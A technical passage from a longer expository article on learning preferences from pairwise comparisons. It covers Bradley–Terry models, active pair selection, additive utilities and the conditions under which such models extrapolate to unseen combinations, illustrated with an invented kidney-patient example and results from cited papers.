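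Ge and colleagues prove an impossibility result for the case where the pairs are given. Suppose the source supplies the same pair repeatedly, and the two options are so similar that a person picks the better one with probability ½ + t. If t is e^(−1/ε), the learner needs at least on the order of e^(1/ε) answers, which is about 485 million when ε is 5%. Their argument proves more than they state. Because t can be arbitrarily small, no finite number of comparisons is enough for every possible source of pairs.

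The result applies to the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller models, but it relies on an extreme source of pairs and a strict measure of error. Choosing the wrong patient when the utilities differ by 0.1 counts as a full mistake, even though it loses only 0.1. Ge and colleagues also show that learning becomes efficient again when, roughly, the features vary continuously, without concentrating in any narrow region or taking extreme values. Near ties are then rare, and the number of comparisons needed grows only as a power of m and 1/ε. A grid of 81 patients is not continuous, so the theorem does not cover it, and the smallest nonzero utility gap sets the limit instead.

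### Recovering the weights

A learner can predict every answer correctly and still know nothing about the weights. Suppose the data contain only the 1,215 patient pairs whose answers follow from the directions of the features alone, and the person answers without noise. There is then no information in the answers about how the person weighs a dependent against a decade of life. Ge and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that no amount of passive data guarantees accurate weights.

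Noise can help here, because how often each option is chosen indicates the size of the utility difference as well as its direction. This depends on using the right link function. If the learner assumes a logistic link and the true link is different, it will infer the wrong weights from the frequencies.

Even with the right link, the pairs have to test every weight. Bower and Balzano prove that the weights are learnable if and only if the feature differences in the pairs span the whole space. For example, if the two patients in every pair drink the same amount, the weight on drinking cannot be learned from the data. The smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the λ in their bound, measures how far the data are from failing this condition. It equals the mean squared utility difference across the pairs when the weight vector has length one and points in the least-tested direction. For random pairs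 of the 81 patients, it is 0.225 under the additive model and 0.025 under the unrestricted one. Ge and colleagues show that a learner who can choose the pairs avoids this problem and recovers the weights efficiently, with or without noise.

### Choosing the best option from thin data

People often use a preference model to pick the option with the highest score, and this can go wrong even when the data-weighted error is tiny. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four options and two yes/no features. In terms of patients, suppose that heavy drinking lowers utility by 1.0 and a slightly longer life gain raises it by 0.1:

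| Patient | True utility | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Drinker, longer gain | −0.9 | n − 1 |
| Drinker, shorter gain | −1.0 | n |
| Non-drinker, shorter gain | 0 | 1 |
| Non-drinker, longer gain | 0.1 | 0 |

All but one of the comparisons are between the two drinkers. The remaining one is between the drinker with the shorter gain and the non-drinker with the shorter gain, and the person picks the drinker 27% of the time. When that happens, the fitted model treats drinking as an advantage, and the patient it scores highest is a drinker whose true utility is at least 1.0 below the best.

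More data of the same kind will not correct this. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, and for large n it is about 0.27. The additive model is exactly right in this example. Their bound on the error still holds because only one pair in n tests the weight on drinking, so even a huge error in that weight adds almost nothing to the average.

Zhu and colleagues fix this with a pessimistic estimate. The learner considers all the weights within the error bound of the fitted ones. It scores each option by the lowest utility that any of these weights gives it, relative to a fixed reference option, and picks the option with the highest score. If the reference is the non-drinker with the shorter gain, both drinkers score badly, because the weight on drinking could be almost anything. The other non-drinker differs from the reference only in life gained,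 and the weight on life gained can be estimated accurately from the data. The rule therefore picks a non-drinker, and its loss shrinks like 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, when the data cover the best option well, no method can improve on this approach by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

The choice of reference matters a great deal. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common option in the data. In their example, that would be the drinker with the shorter gain, who appears in every comparison. Estimates for the non-drinkers are uncertain relative to that patient, so the cautious rule would keep choosing drinkers. This is consistent with the theorem, because its guarantee depends on how well the data connect the best option to the reference. Developers of language models often add a penalty during training that keeps the model close to its original behaviour,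 and Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a justification for this penalty.

### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues bring near ties and poor coverage together in one bound, which applies to any class of models. They start from the fact that a model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in the utility difference is smaller than the true difference, which they call the margin. For any threshold k, the share of pairs in the right order is at least

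(share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × complexity/(k² × connectivity)

where D is a constant. The complexity term grows with the size of the class and shrinks as data accumulate. Connectivity measures how much an error on the options of interest must show up in the training pairs. For linear models it reduces to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, much like λ above. The price of this generality is a slower rate: for linear models, the bound on the squared error shrinks like 1/√n, rather than 1/n as in the bound of Zhu and colleagues.

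*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) applies the same two quantities to a common way of generating training pairs, which compares the best of N language model replies with an independent reply. The choice of N can affect both the margins and the connectivity.

Pukdee and colleagues also tested the idea on four public sets of preferences between language-model replies. They trained a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each set, using the same fixed features. They then tested all four models on pairs from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose set, using a separate reward model's preferences as the correct answers.

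| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The numbers of comparisons and parameters were the same in every row, yet accuracy varied by eight points. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which have large margins but poor connectivity to the test pairs, were the least accurate. SHP has the best connectivity and the smallest margins. But four datasets are too few to separate these effects from differences in subject matter. The two weakest datasets focus on safety, and the strongest had an advantage because it was tested on its own kind of data. Connectivity also doesn't explain the order of the bottom two, since PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF and was slightly more accurate.

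## How choosing the comparisons saves more

A learner that chooses its own pairs can fix a balanced list in advance or pick each pair based on earlier answers. The additive assumption helps with both because it leaves the learner only a few parameters to find. The savings in comparisons are very large if people answer without noise, but much smaller if their answers are noisy.

### Nine patients instead of 81

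Nine well-chosen patients are enough to estimate all eight parameters of the additive model. The last column gives their utilities under the invented numbers:

| Patient | Dependents | Decades gained | Drinks per day | Crimes | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
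| 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.9 |

Statisticians call this an orthogonal array. For any two features, each of the nine combinations of levels appears exactly once. To find the effect of two dependents, we subtract the average utility of patients 1 to 3 from that of patients 7 to 9. Both groups contain every level of the other features once, so those features' contributions cancel. The difference is 3.2/3 + 0.4/3 = 1.2, which is the correct value.

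A learner is given comparisons rather than utilities, but eight comparisons that link the nine patients without a loop have full rank, so the eight utility differences determine the eight parameters. Comparing patient 1 with each of the others is one way to choose them.

One answer to each question is not enough, because it shows only which patient the person chose, and that choice may be a mistake. To estimate the size of a difference, the learner has to repeat the question and count how often the person chooses each patient. If the true difference is 0.8, 50 answers give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.3, so eight questions at that precision take 400 answers.

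The choice of questions also affects how many answers the learner needs. The next table compares five designs by the number of answers that give the same mean squared error in predicted utility differences, treating all answers as equally informative:

| Design | Distinct questions | Answers needed, relative to random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of the 81 patients | 3,240 | 100% |
| All pairs of the nine patients | 36 | 90% |
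| Each of the nine against a patient who differs in every feature | 9 | 68% |
| Patient 1 against each of the other eight | 8 | 160% |
| The baseline against each patient who differs in one feature | 8 | 360% |

In the third design, the opponent has every feature moved up one level, with the highest level wrapping round to the lowest, so each answer gives information about all four features. The last design needs so many answers because each one gives information about only a single parameter.

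In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) prove a general condition under which a fixed design minimises the largest error in predicted differences. The nine pairs of the third design meet this condition. They also show that a design for m parameters never needs more than m(m + 1)/2 distinct questions, which is 36 for the patients.

But some answers are more informative than others. With the invented utilities, the third design pairs patient 9, whose utility is 1.9, with an opponent whose utility is −1.3, and patient 9 wins 96% of the time. Such predictable pairs reduce the saving over random choice from about a third to about 15%.

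Random pairs do well here because the grid is balanced. Choosing the pairs helps more when informative ones are rare, as in the earlier example where only one pair in n tested the weight on drinking. Mukherjee and colleagues tried their method on 2,000 questions from each of two public datasets of language-model replies, with simulated answers. On Anthropic's dataset, it needed 300 comparisons to match the accuracy that the next-best methods, including random choice, reached after 1,000. On the Nectar dataset, where each answer ranked five replies, it needed 150 rankings to match what those methods reached after 500.

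### Halving the set of possible weights

Suppose a person cares only about dependents and life gained, with non-negative weights that sum to one, so the weight on dependents is between 0 and 1. Suppose also that they answer without noise. Each question has a threshold, and the person picks the first option if their weight on dependents is above it and the second if it is below. A learner that always sets the threshold at the middle of the remaining range halves that range with every answer, so seven questions narrow it to 1/128. With random thresholds, narrowing it to 1% typically takes about 200 questions. For ten times the precision, halving takes three or four more questions, while random thresholds take ten times as many. The number of questions under halving grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error.

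With more features, each answer cuts the version space, the set of weight vectors consistent with the answers so far, along a flat boundary. Ge and colleagues use this in an algorithm for m non-negative weights that sum to one. For each of the m − 1 free dimensions in turn, it builds a pair of options whose boundary passes through the middle of the version space, asks which option is preferred, and keeps the half that agrees with the answer. When the width in that dimension falls below 2ε/√(m − 1), it moves to the next. The centre of the final box is within ε of the true weights.

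Learning m weights this way takes on the order of m log(√m/ε) questions. For ε = 0.01, ideal halving needs about 21 questions for four weights and 56 for eight, whereas no amount of passive data guarantees accurate weights.

The learner has to construct the pairs it needs, so it must have the mapping from options to features and be able to find options with the required differences. The proof allows for some inaccuracy, since a cut that misses the middle by a tenth of the width still removes 40% of the range. A grid of 81 patients has too few pairs to determine the weights this precisely, but a learner can still use it to find the person's ranking.

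### Finding a complete ranking

Sorting N options without assuming any structure takes about N log₂ N comparisons, or roughly 510 for the patients. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) places each option at a known point in m dimensions and assumes that the person prefers options closer to some unknown ideal point. Linear utilities are a special case. The paper shows that this structure reduces the average number of comparisons to a constant multiple of m log N.

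Their algorithm adds the options one at a time in random order. It works out how each new option compares with every earlier one, asking a question only when previous answers don't settle the result. Once k options are ranked, the chance that a comparison is still unsettled is of order m/k². The next option involves k comparisons, so it needs about m/k questions, and summing over all N options gives a total of about m log N. In simulations with 100 options and up to 100 dimensions, the algorithm never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum number of questions.

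The average holds only if the positions are known, the answers are consistent, and no ranking is much likelier than the others. Even in two dimensions, an unlucky arrangement can require N − 1 questions. The theorem also assumes that the points have no special alignments, so it doesn't cover a regular grid like the one the patients form. We can still bound what perfect halving would achieve on that grid. A linear ranking would take about 23 halvings, compared with the earlier count of about 60 for an additive one.

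If the pairs are chosen at random, Jamieson and Nowak's formula implies that a learner in eight dimensions needs at least 92% of all pairs for an even chance of determining the ranking. The gap between random and well-chosen pairs is this large because Jamieson and Nowak require every pair to be right. As the previous section showed, about 900 random noiseless answers are enough to get 95% of the patient pairs right.

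### What noise does to halving

Halving leads the learner towards near ties, where noisy answers are least reliable. Ge and colleagues therefore repeat every question and take the majority answer. If the vote is too close, the weights must lie near the boundary, and the algorithm stops searching in that dimension.

A question may need a very large number of repeats because, with a logistic link and a weight vector at the edge of the tolerance, an answer is correct with a probability of only about ½ + ε/(4√(m − 1)). The number of repeats grows with the inverse square of the excess over ½, so it is of order m/ε². For four weights and ε = 0.01, this means about 480,000 repeats of a single question, before any allowance for the confidence level. The paper's figure of order √m/ε for the logistic case does not follow from its theorem. The total still grows only as a power of m and 1/ε, as the paper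 concludes, but its claim that noisy active learning needs far fewer answers than passive learning does not hold.

No method of choosing pairs can restore logarithmic sample complexity. The information in a Bradley–Terry answer, p(1 − p), is at most 1/4, so if the features are bounded, the error in the weights can shrink no faster than 1/√n. Choosing the pairs still helps because it reduces the constant factor in the error and ensures that the comparisons test every weight.

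Jamieson and Nowak keep a logarithmic rate with noise, but they assume that the chance of a wrong answer stays below some fixed level under one half, even for near ties. They also consider a person who repeats the same mistake whenever the same question comes up. In that case, they compare both options with others that probably lie between them and take a majority vote of the results. They tested this on human similarity judgements of 100 audio signals, placed in two or three dimensions. In two dimensions, the algorithm used 14.5% of the comparisons and got 31% of the pairs wrong. In three, it used 18.5% and got 29% wrong. The spatial model fitted to all the data already disagreed with 23% and 21% of the judgements, respectively, so most of the error came from the assumed structure or from noise in the judgements.

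### Asking about the most uncertain pair

For logistic models, a common alternative to halving is to ask about the pair whose utility difference the learner knows least well. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use this rule to learn how an individual user weighs a few qualities of a reply. Write z for the difference in features between two options. Each round then has four steps:

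1. Fit the weights to all the answers so far, with a small penalty on large weights.
2. Compute the matrix H = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ + βI, where the sum runs over the pairs already asked, p is the fitted probability for each pair, and β comes from the penalty. H measures how much the answers reveal about each combination of weights.
3. For every candidate pair, calculate the uncertainty √(zᵀH⁻¹z).
4. Ask about the pair with the highest value, and add the answer to the data.

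Suppose the pairs in 40 earlier comparisons differed only in drinking and the pairs in five others differed only in dependents, each by one unit and with p(1 − p) = 0.2. Ignoring the penalty, H has 8 on its diagonal for drinking and 1 for dependents. The uncertainty is √(1/8) = 0.35 for a new pair that differs by one unit in drinking and 1 for a pair that differs by one unit in dependents. A pair that differs by one unit in both has the largest uncertainty, √(1/8 + 1) = 1.06, so the rule picks that pair.

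In Shenfeld and colleagues' test, choosing comparisons this way achieved with 15 answers what random choice needed more than 40 to achieve. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) adapts the idea to neural networks, which have too many parameters for a full matrix H. The method trains the network on a small initial set of answers, finds the few directions in which the parameters moved most during training, and tracks uncertainty only along those.

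The rule above does not account for how predictable the answer to a candidate question is. The information the learner can expect from a question depends on p(1 − p) × zᵀH⁻¹z, and p(1 − p) is largest at a tie, where p = 1/2. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) therefore builds its method on near ties. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) seems to conflict with this, since its method selects pairs that are similar but still distinct enough for a person to answer reliably.

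The two can be reconciled because there are different kinds of near tie. Two almost identical patients have nearly equal utilities, but z is tiny, so comparing them provides little information. Under the invented numbers, a patient with one dependent and four drinks a day also ties with the baseline patient, but that comparison is informative because it sets two large effects against each other. It may also be harder to answer, which the Bradley–Terry model does not account for.

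### Building new options to compare

A learner can also build new options instead of searching a fixed pool. *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning* (Teso, Passerini and Viappiani, 2016) does this for additive utilities. The program looks for two weight vectors that both fit the answers so far but differ as much as possible, constructs the best option under each, and asks the person to compare the two. Either answer removes a large part of the version space. In a test with more than 700,000 possible computer configurations, the program needed 50 to 70 answers from simulated users to find a configuration within 10% of the best.

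Shenfeld and colleagues construct replies in a similar way. They find the direction z with the greatest uncertainty, which is the leading eigenvector of H⁻¹, and generate one reply with features close to z/2 and another with features close to −z/2. This is harder than describing a new patient because a language model has to write text with the required features.

*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) compares selecting pairs with synthesising them for a controller that plans its actions by optimising a learned objective. Training on 20 pairs, selected or synthesised, produced controllers broadly comparable to one trained on 280. The controller from synthesised pairs had peak control inputs about 40% smaller on average. The comparison with 280 pairs does not show how well 20 random pairs would have done.

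### Questions about single features

Additivity also allows questions about one feature at a time. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2007) write each feature's contribution as a scaling constant times a local value, which runs from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The patients have four features, each with one middle level, so there are four unknown local values and four scaling constants.

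The learner can find a local value by asking about gambles. For example, it can ask whether a guaranteed gain of two decades is better than a 60% chance of three decades and a 40% chance of one, all else equal. If the answer is yes, the local value of two decades is at least 0.6. The learner can then repeat the question with different percentages, halving the remaining range each time. With the invented numbers, the local value is 0.8/1.2 = 0.67.

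These local questions suit people, who have difficulty weighing more than five or six features at once. But the answers don't show how much one feature matters compared with another, so, as Braziunas and Boutilier note, the learner must also ask a few questions about complete options. For instance, it could ask someone to choose between a patient who is best only on dependents and one who is best only on life gained.

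Gambles also require a stronger form of additivity than ordinary choices do. The person must be indifferent between any two gambles that give the same chances for each feature separately. For example, an even chance of a patient who is best on both features or one who is worst on both must be as good as an even chance of one who is best on the first and worst on the second or one who is the reverse. Someone who dislikes risk might prefer the second gamble even if their choices between options without risk are additive.

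*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) adds questions about features to ordinary comparisons. The main task used mushrooms with six features of three levels each, and a linear reward that depended on one, three or all six features. People were asked which of two mushrooms was better overall, which was better on each feature, and which features mattered to their choice. If someone leaves r features out of the last answer, the learner can swap the values of any combination of them between the two mushrooms and assume the same preference, which creates up to 2^r − 1 extra comparisons. With both kinds of feature information, the model learned accurate rewards from fewer pairs than with comparisons alone, particularly when few features mattered.

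Those first tests used simulated answers, but a study with 36 people supported the same conclusion. Twelve people answered each type of question, with 30 questions per person. Peng and colleagues gave the participants a linear reward to apply, so the study tested whether people could answer such questions, not whether their own preferences are additive.

The results on effort are hard to interpret. Participants who answered feature questions took longer, were more frustrated and found it harder to describe their preferences than those who only compared mushrooms. Those who also described the important features showed no significant increase on any of these measures, even though they had more to do. Each group had only 12 participants, so chance could explain this discrepancy.

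The swapping step can also introduce errors, because people may leave out a feature that matters a little. For example, a person might choose a patient with one dependent, one decade gained and no crimes (utility 1.0) over one with no dependents, two decades gained and one crime (0.5), and mention only dependents and life gained. Swapping the criminal records changes the utilities to 0.7 and 0.8, so the copied answer is wrong. Some preferences also may not break down into features. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but doesn't care about the size, colour or bounciness of balls.

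### Interactions these designs cannot reveal

Designs that rely more heavily on additivity are less able to test it. If the learner changes only one feature at a time from the baseline, two changes never appear together, so no answer can reveal an interaction. For one participant in the kidney study, life gained seemed to matter only when the patient had no dependents. The baseline patient has no dependents, so the learner would measure the full value of life gained and wrongly apply it to patients with dependents.

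The orthogonal array varies features together, but its nine utilities depend on nine unknowns (a constant and eight parameters). An additive model can therefore fit any nine utilities perfectly, so these data cannot be used to test it. Any interaction between features biases the estimated effects of single features.

Adaptive methods can also miss errors in the structure they assume. Jamieson and Nowak's basic algorithm skips every comparison whose answer follows from the assumed structure and the earlier answers, but only those comparisons could have shown the structure to be wrong.

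## When an additive model can predict unseen combinations

When two features have two levels each, an additive model can work out the utility of the fourth option from the other three. Call the levels a₁ and a₂ for one feature and b₁ and b₂ for the other, with functions f and g. Then

u(a₂, b₂) = f(a₂) + g(b₂)
= [f(a₂) + g(b₁)] + [f(a₁) + g(b₂)] − [f(a₁) + g(b₁)]
= u(a₂, b₁) + u(a₁, b₂) − u(a₁, b₁)

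In the earlier example, the kidney data include patients who have four drinks a day and patients with two crimes, but nobody with both. With the invented numbers, the baseline patient has a utility of 0, a patient who differs only in drinking has −1.0, and one who differs only in crimes has −0.6. In an additive model, a patient with both must then have −1.0 − 0.6 − 0 = −1.6. The Bradley–Terry model gives that patient a 17% chance of being chosen over the baseline patient, although no one has answered a question about the combination. If drinking and crimes interact, the predicted utility is wrong by the size of the interaction.

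The learner sees comparisons rather than utilities, so for this prediction it needs one comparison between the baseline patient and the drinker and another between the baseline patient and the offender. Some questions about the new patient need only one comparison. For example, an additive model gives the same answer when comparing the patient who has both traits with the offender as when comparing the drinker with the baseline patient.

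### The span test

The same reasoning applies to every model that is linear in its parameters, which includes all additive models on a finite grid. As before, let z = φ(x) − φ(y) be the feature difference of a pair, so that the utility difference is w · z. Suppose the learner has enough answers to know this difference for the observed pairs z₁, …, z_n. These data determine the utility difference of a new pair z* exactly when z* lies in the span of the observed ones, meaning that there are numbers c₁, …, c_n with

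z* = c₁z₁ + … + c_n z_n

If z* is a linear combination of the observed z_i, then w · z* is the same combination of the known differences w · z_i. Otherwise, there is a direction v with v · z_i = 0 for every observed pair but v · z* ≠ 0. Adding a multiple of v to the weights changes no observed difference but can move the prediction w · z* to any value.

Bower and Balzano's condition, that the observed differences span the whole space, is necessary to recover every weight, but not to predict an individual comparison. If the patients in the data differ only in drinks and crimes, a learner can't estimate the weight on dependents, but it can still predict the choice between any two patients who match on dependents and life gained.

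*Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) proves a version of the span test for a different task, predicting the effect of an untried perturbation. The effect is predictable if the perturbation's difference from a reference lies in the span of the differences already observed. The proof assumes that effects are linear in the perturbation.

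The test assumes that the learner knows the sizes of the utility differences, but noiseless answers give only their signs. If the baseline patient beats both the drinker and the offender, the baseline patient also beats someone with both problems. But those two answers don't show whether the drinker beats the offender, even though that pair lies in the span. With signs alone, the learner can only add differences that have the same sign, and comparing the drinker with the offender requires subtracting one difference from the other.

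### Linked cells in a grid

For two features, the span test has a simple picture. Take dependents and drinks, with the other two features at their lowest levels. The nine possible patients depend on four free parameters, so four comparisons among five patients can be enough. In this table, brackets mark the four patients who are missing from the data:

| | 0 drinks | 2 drinks | 4 drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
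| 0 dependents | 0 | (−0.5) | (−1.0) |
| 1 dependent | 1.0 | 0.5 | (0) |
| 2 dependents | (1.2) | 0.7 | 0.2 |

When three corners of a rectangle are known, the four-cell rule gives the fourth. The patient with no dependents and two drinks has a value of 0 + 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. The same rule gives 1.2 and 0 for two other cells. The learner can then use the −0.5 to work out the top right corner, which is −0.5 + 0.2 − 0.7 = −1.0.

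A simple graph shows in advance whether this will work. It has one dot for each level of each feature, six in all, and a line for each patient in the data, joining that patient's two levels. The data determine the whole grid if and only if the lines connect all six dots into one piece. This takes at least five lines, and two features with d levels each need at least 2d − 1 patients, out of d² possible combinations. *Compositional Risk Minimization*, the classification paper mentioned in the first section, builds such a set step by step. Once a block of the grid is known, adding one cell that shares a row or column with the block extends it by a whole column or row.

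Five patients are not enough if they fall into separate groups. Suppose the data contain the four patients with at most one dependent and at most two drinks, plus one patient with two dependents and four drinks, whose utility is 0.2. Comparisons can establish that two dependents and four drinks are together worth 0.2, but not how much each contributes. The true values are 1.2 for two dependents and −1.0 for four drinks, but −1.8 and 2.0 would fit just as well. A non-drinker with two dependents has a 77% chance of being chosen over the baseline patient under the first pair of values and a 14% chance under the second. More comparisons among the same five patients cannot distinguish between the two pairs. A program that penalises large weights would estimate both values as 0.1 and report a chance of 52%, with no indication that this number comes from the penalty rather than the data.

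With more than two features, the learner can sometimes predict an option even though no rectangle has three known corners. The nine-patient array in the previous section is an example. Any two of its patients share exactly one feature level, so no three of them are corners of a rectangle, yet together they determine all 81 utilities. The best possible patient has two dependents, three decades gained, no drinks and no crimes. Using the numbering in that table, the prediction is

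⅔u₉ + ⅓(u₁ + u₆ + u₈) − ⅓(u₂ + u₄) = 2.4

which is the correct value.

### How errors add up

In practice the known utilities are estimates, so their errors affect the predictions. Suppose each known cell has an independent error with standard deviation s. The four-cell rule combines three known cells, so its prediction error has a standard deviation of √3 × s, or about 1.7s. The prediction for the top right corner of the table above combines all five known cells, so its error has a standard deviation of √5 × s, or about 2.2s.

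The choice of cells can matter more than their number. If a study measures the baseline patient and the eight who differ from the baseline in one feature, predicting a patient who differs in all four features means adding four estimates and subtracting the baseline three times, which gives an error of √13 × s, or about 3.6s. With the same number of patients, the nine-patient array has an error of only s for each of the 81 patients, because each prediction combines several estimates with small multipliers.

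For comparisons, suppose 50 people choose between the drinker and the baseline, and another 50 choose between the offender and the baseline. The standard error is then about 0.3 for each utility difference and 0.43 for their sum, −1.6. The 95% interval for the chance of choosing the patient with both problems over the baseline runs from 8% to 32%.

How bad can the worst case be? Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, answer this for additive functions when the test data contain roughly the same feature values as the training data but in different combinations. For two discrete features, they prove that

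test error ≤ (2/λ₂) × r × training error

where both errors are mean squares. The number r is the largest ratio between a level's frequency in the test data and its frequency in the training data. The number λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix, the normalised Laplacian, that describes the dots and lines above. It is zero when the graph is in separate pieces, small when only a thin bridge joins two parts, and 1 when every combination is equally common.

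The next table gives the bound for three training sets, each with five equally common patients. All nine patients are equally common in the test. The last column gives the largest ratio that can occur.

| Five training patients | λ₂ | Bound on the error ratio | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row and first column of the grid | 0.33 | 10 | 5 |
| The staircase in the table above | 0.19 | 17 | 6.6 |
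| Four in one block and one apart | 0 | none | unlimited |

A similar result covers any number of continuous features, as long as each pair of features is jointly normal and each feature has the same distribution in training and test. The factor is at most d/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, the factor is at most 20. The condition on the data is much the same as for a linear model, even though the functions may have any shape.

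Dong and Ma study regression, in which the learner sees measurements of the function itself, and leave classification as an open question. Preference learning lies somewhere between the two. In an additive model, the difference in utility between two options is a sum of functions, one for each feature of each option, so the argument should apply wherever the learner can accurately estimate the log-odds of a choice. This is difficult for pairs in which one option is almost always chosen.

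### New values of a feature

Three dependents is a new level, and an additive model has a separate number for each level, so the data provide no information about the number for three. In the span test, φ needs an extra entry for the new level, and that entry is zero in every observed difference.

A linear model does make a prediction, because it uses the number of dependents as a numeric feature. Going from two to three is the same difference as going from one to two, so it lies in the span by assumption. In the running example, the model would average the unequal steps of 1.0 and 0.2 into a weight of about 0.6 and add 0.6 for the third dependent, although the pattern suggests a much smaller step.

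A linear model can fit well within the observed range and still be wrong outside it. The invented effect of drinking is exactly linear up to four drinks, so a linear model would give six drinks −1.5. But someone who refuses a transplant to anyone above five drinks would give the same answers about all 81 patients. If we know that more drinking is never better, we can conclude only that six drinks are worth −1.0 or less. *Engression* (2023), a work on predicting outside the observed range, states that in ordinary models, where noise is added to the function's output, two increasing functions can agree everywhere in the data and differ by any amount beyond it.

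Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*. They call a problem compositional only if every component value in the test also occurs in training. They call it interpolation if training lacks a value in the middle of a feature's range, and extrapolation if it lacks one at either end.

### Sums inside other models

The four-cell rule requires a sum somewhere in the model, but the learner doesn't have to observe the sum directly. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) studies models that generate images. A decoder turns hidden variables, such as the positions of two balls, into a picture. It is additive if the picture is a sum of one image per object. The learner is given only the pictures, so it must infer both the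 hidden variables and the functions.

The theory of additive decoders assumes that the true decoder is additive, smooth and invertible, and that each object's image depends on its variables in a sufficiently nonlinear way. Under these assumptions, an additive decoder that perfectly reconstructs the training pictures separates the objects from one another. It can also draw any combination of object states if it has seen each state separately, which is called Cartesian-product extrapolation. For instance, it can draw both balls high up after seeing only pictures in which at least one is low. The theory excludes discrete hidden variables, so it would not cover a grid like that of the 81 patients.

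The theorem is about images, but one remark in the paper applies directly to preferences. If a known invertible function transforms the sum, the learner can undo that function and proceed as before. The logistic link is such a function, and converting probabilities into log-odds undoes it. Preference learners are also usually given the features, so they don't have to infer them, which is the harder half of the problem.

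Wiedemer and colleagues replace the sum with any known rule for combining components. The task is again to generate images, here from known descriptions, such as a picture of two shapes in which one may hide part of the other. The rule must be smooth enough, the test must contain no new component values, and the training data must vary enough to reveal how each component changes. Under these conditions, a model that uses the correct rule and fits the training distribution perfectly is right on every new combination. This guarantee relies on the learner knowing how the parts combine, and addition is the simplest case.

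As with the separated patients above, the theorem needs connected training data, but its stated conditions omit this requirement. Suppose two features in the training data are always either both between 0 and 1 or both between 2 and 3, and the true rule adds a function of each feature. A learner could add 1 to the first function and subtract 1 from the second throughout the upper range, joining the pieces smoothly across the gap. It would fit the training data and satisfy every stated condition, but it would be wrong by 1 on each mixed combination. The argument recovers each function by integrating its slope, which cannot be done across a gap in the data.

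*Compositional Risk Minimization* places the sum inside an exponent. Its task is classification, such as recognising the type of bird and the background in a photograph when one of the four combinations never occurs in training. It assumes that the probability of a photograph x, given attributes z₁, …, z_m, is

p(x | z) = exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − … − E_m(x, z_m)) / Z(z)

where each E_i, called an energy, depends on one attribute, and Z(z) makes the probabilities sum to one. If a model of this form matches the true distribution for every combination in the training data, it also matches for every combination that passes the span test with multipliers that sum to one. For combinations that fail the test, no such guarantee is possible.

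The paper also estimates how many randomly drawn combinations a learner needs. With m attributes of d values each, about 2c(md + d ln d) draws are enough to determine all d^m combinations with probability at least 1 − 1/c, when d is large. For ten attributes with 20 values each and a probability of 95%, this is about 10,400 draws, compared with ten trillion combinations. The formula greatly overestimates the number needed for small grids. In the kidney example, it gives about 600 random patients, although 20 are enough more than 99% of the time.

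Z(z) is not additive like the energies, so the method has to recalculate it for each new combination. In experiments on a standard dataset of bird photographs, with one group removed from training, accuracy on the worst-classified group was 43.0% with ordinary training, 78.7% with the additive method, and 55.7% with the additive method without the recalculation. The gain was much smaller on NICO++, a dataset with 360 groups, where the additive method reached 40.3% and ordinary training 35.3%.

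### Why flexible networks can fail on additive tasks

These guarantees require the model itself to have the right structure. They don't apply to a model that can represent any function, even if the true function is additive. Dong and Ma prove that even a two-layer network can fit the training data perfectly and be wrong by any amount on points separate from those data.

An experiment compared two networks trained on data from an additive function. The additive network was a sum of two smaller networks, and the other was unrestricted. Their errors on familiar combinations were nearly the same, 0.00100 and 0.00105. When the combinations shifted, the additive network's error rose to 0.00118 and the unrestricted network's to 0.01235.

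Wiedemer and colleagues found an even larger gap with pictures of two shapes. They trained one model with the correct combining rule and one without it, using pictures in which one of the shapes was always in a fixed base state. Both models explained about 95% of the variation in the training pictures. Over all combinations, the model with the correct rule still explained 95%, while the other did worse than a constant prediction, with an R² of −0.5.

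Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, offer an explanation. They analyse kernel models, which predict by weighing the similarity of a new input to each training example, and which approximate some neural networks well. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. For inputs with two components, every such model then has the form

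f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

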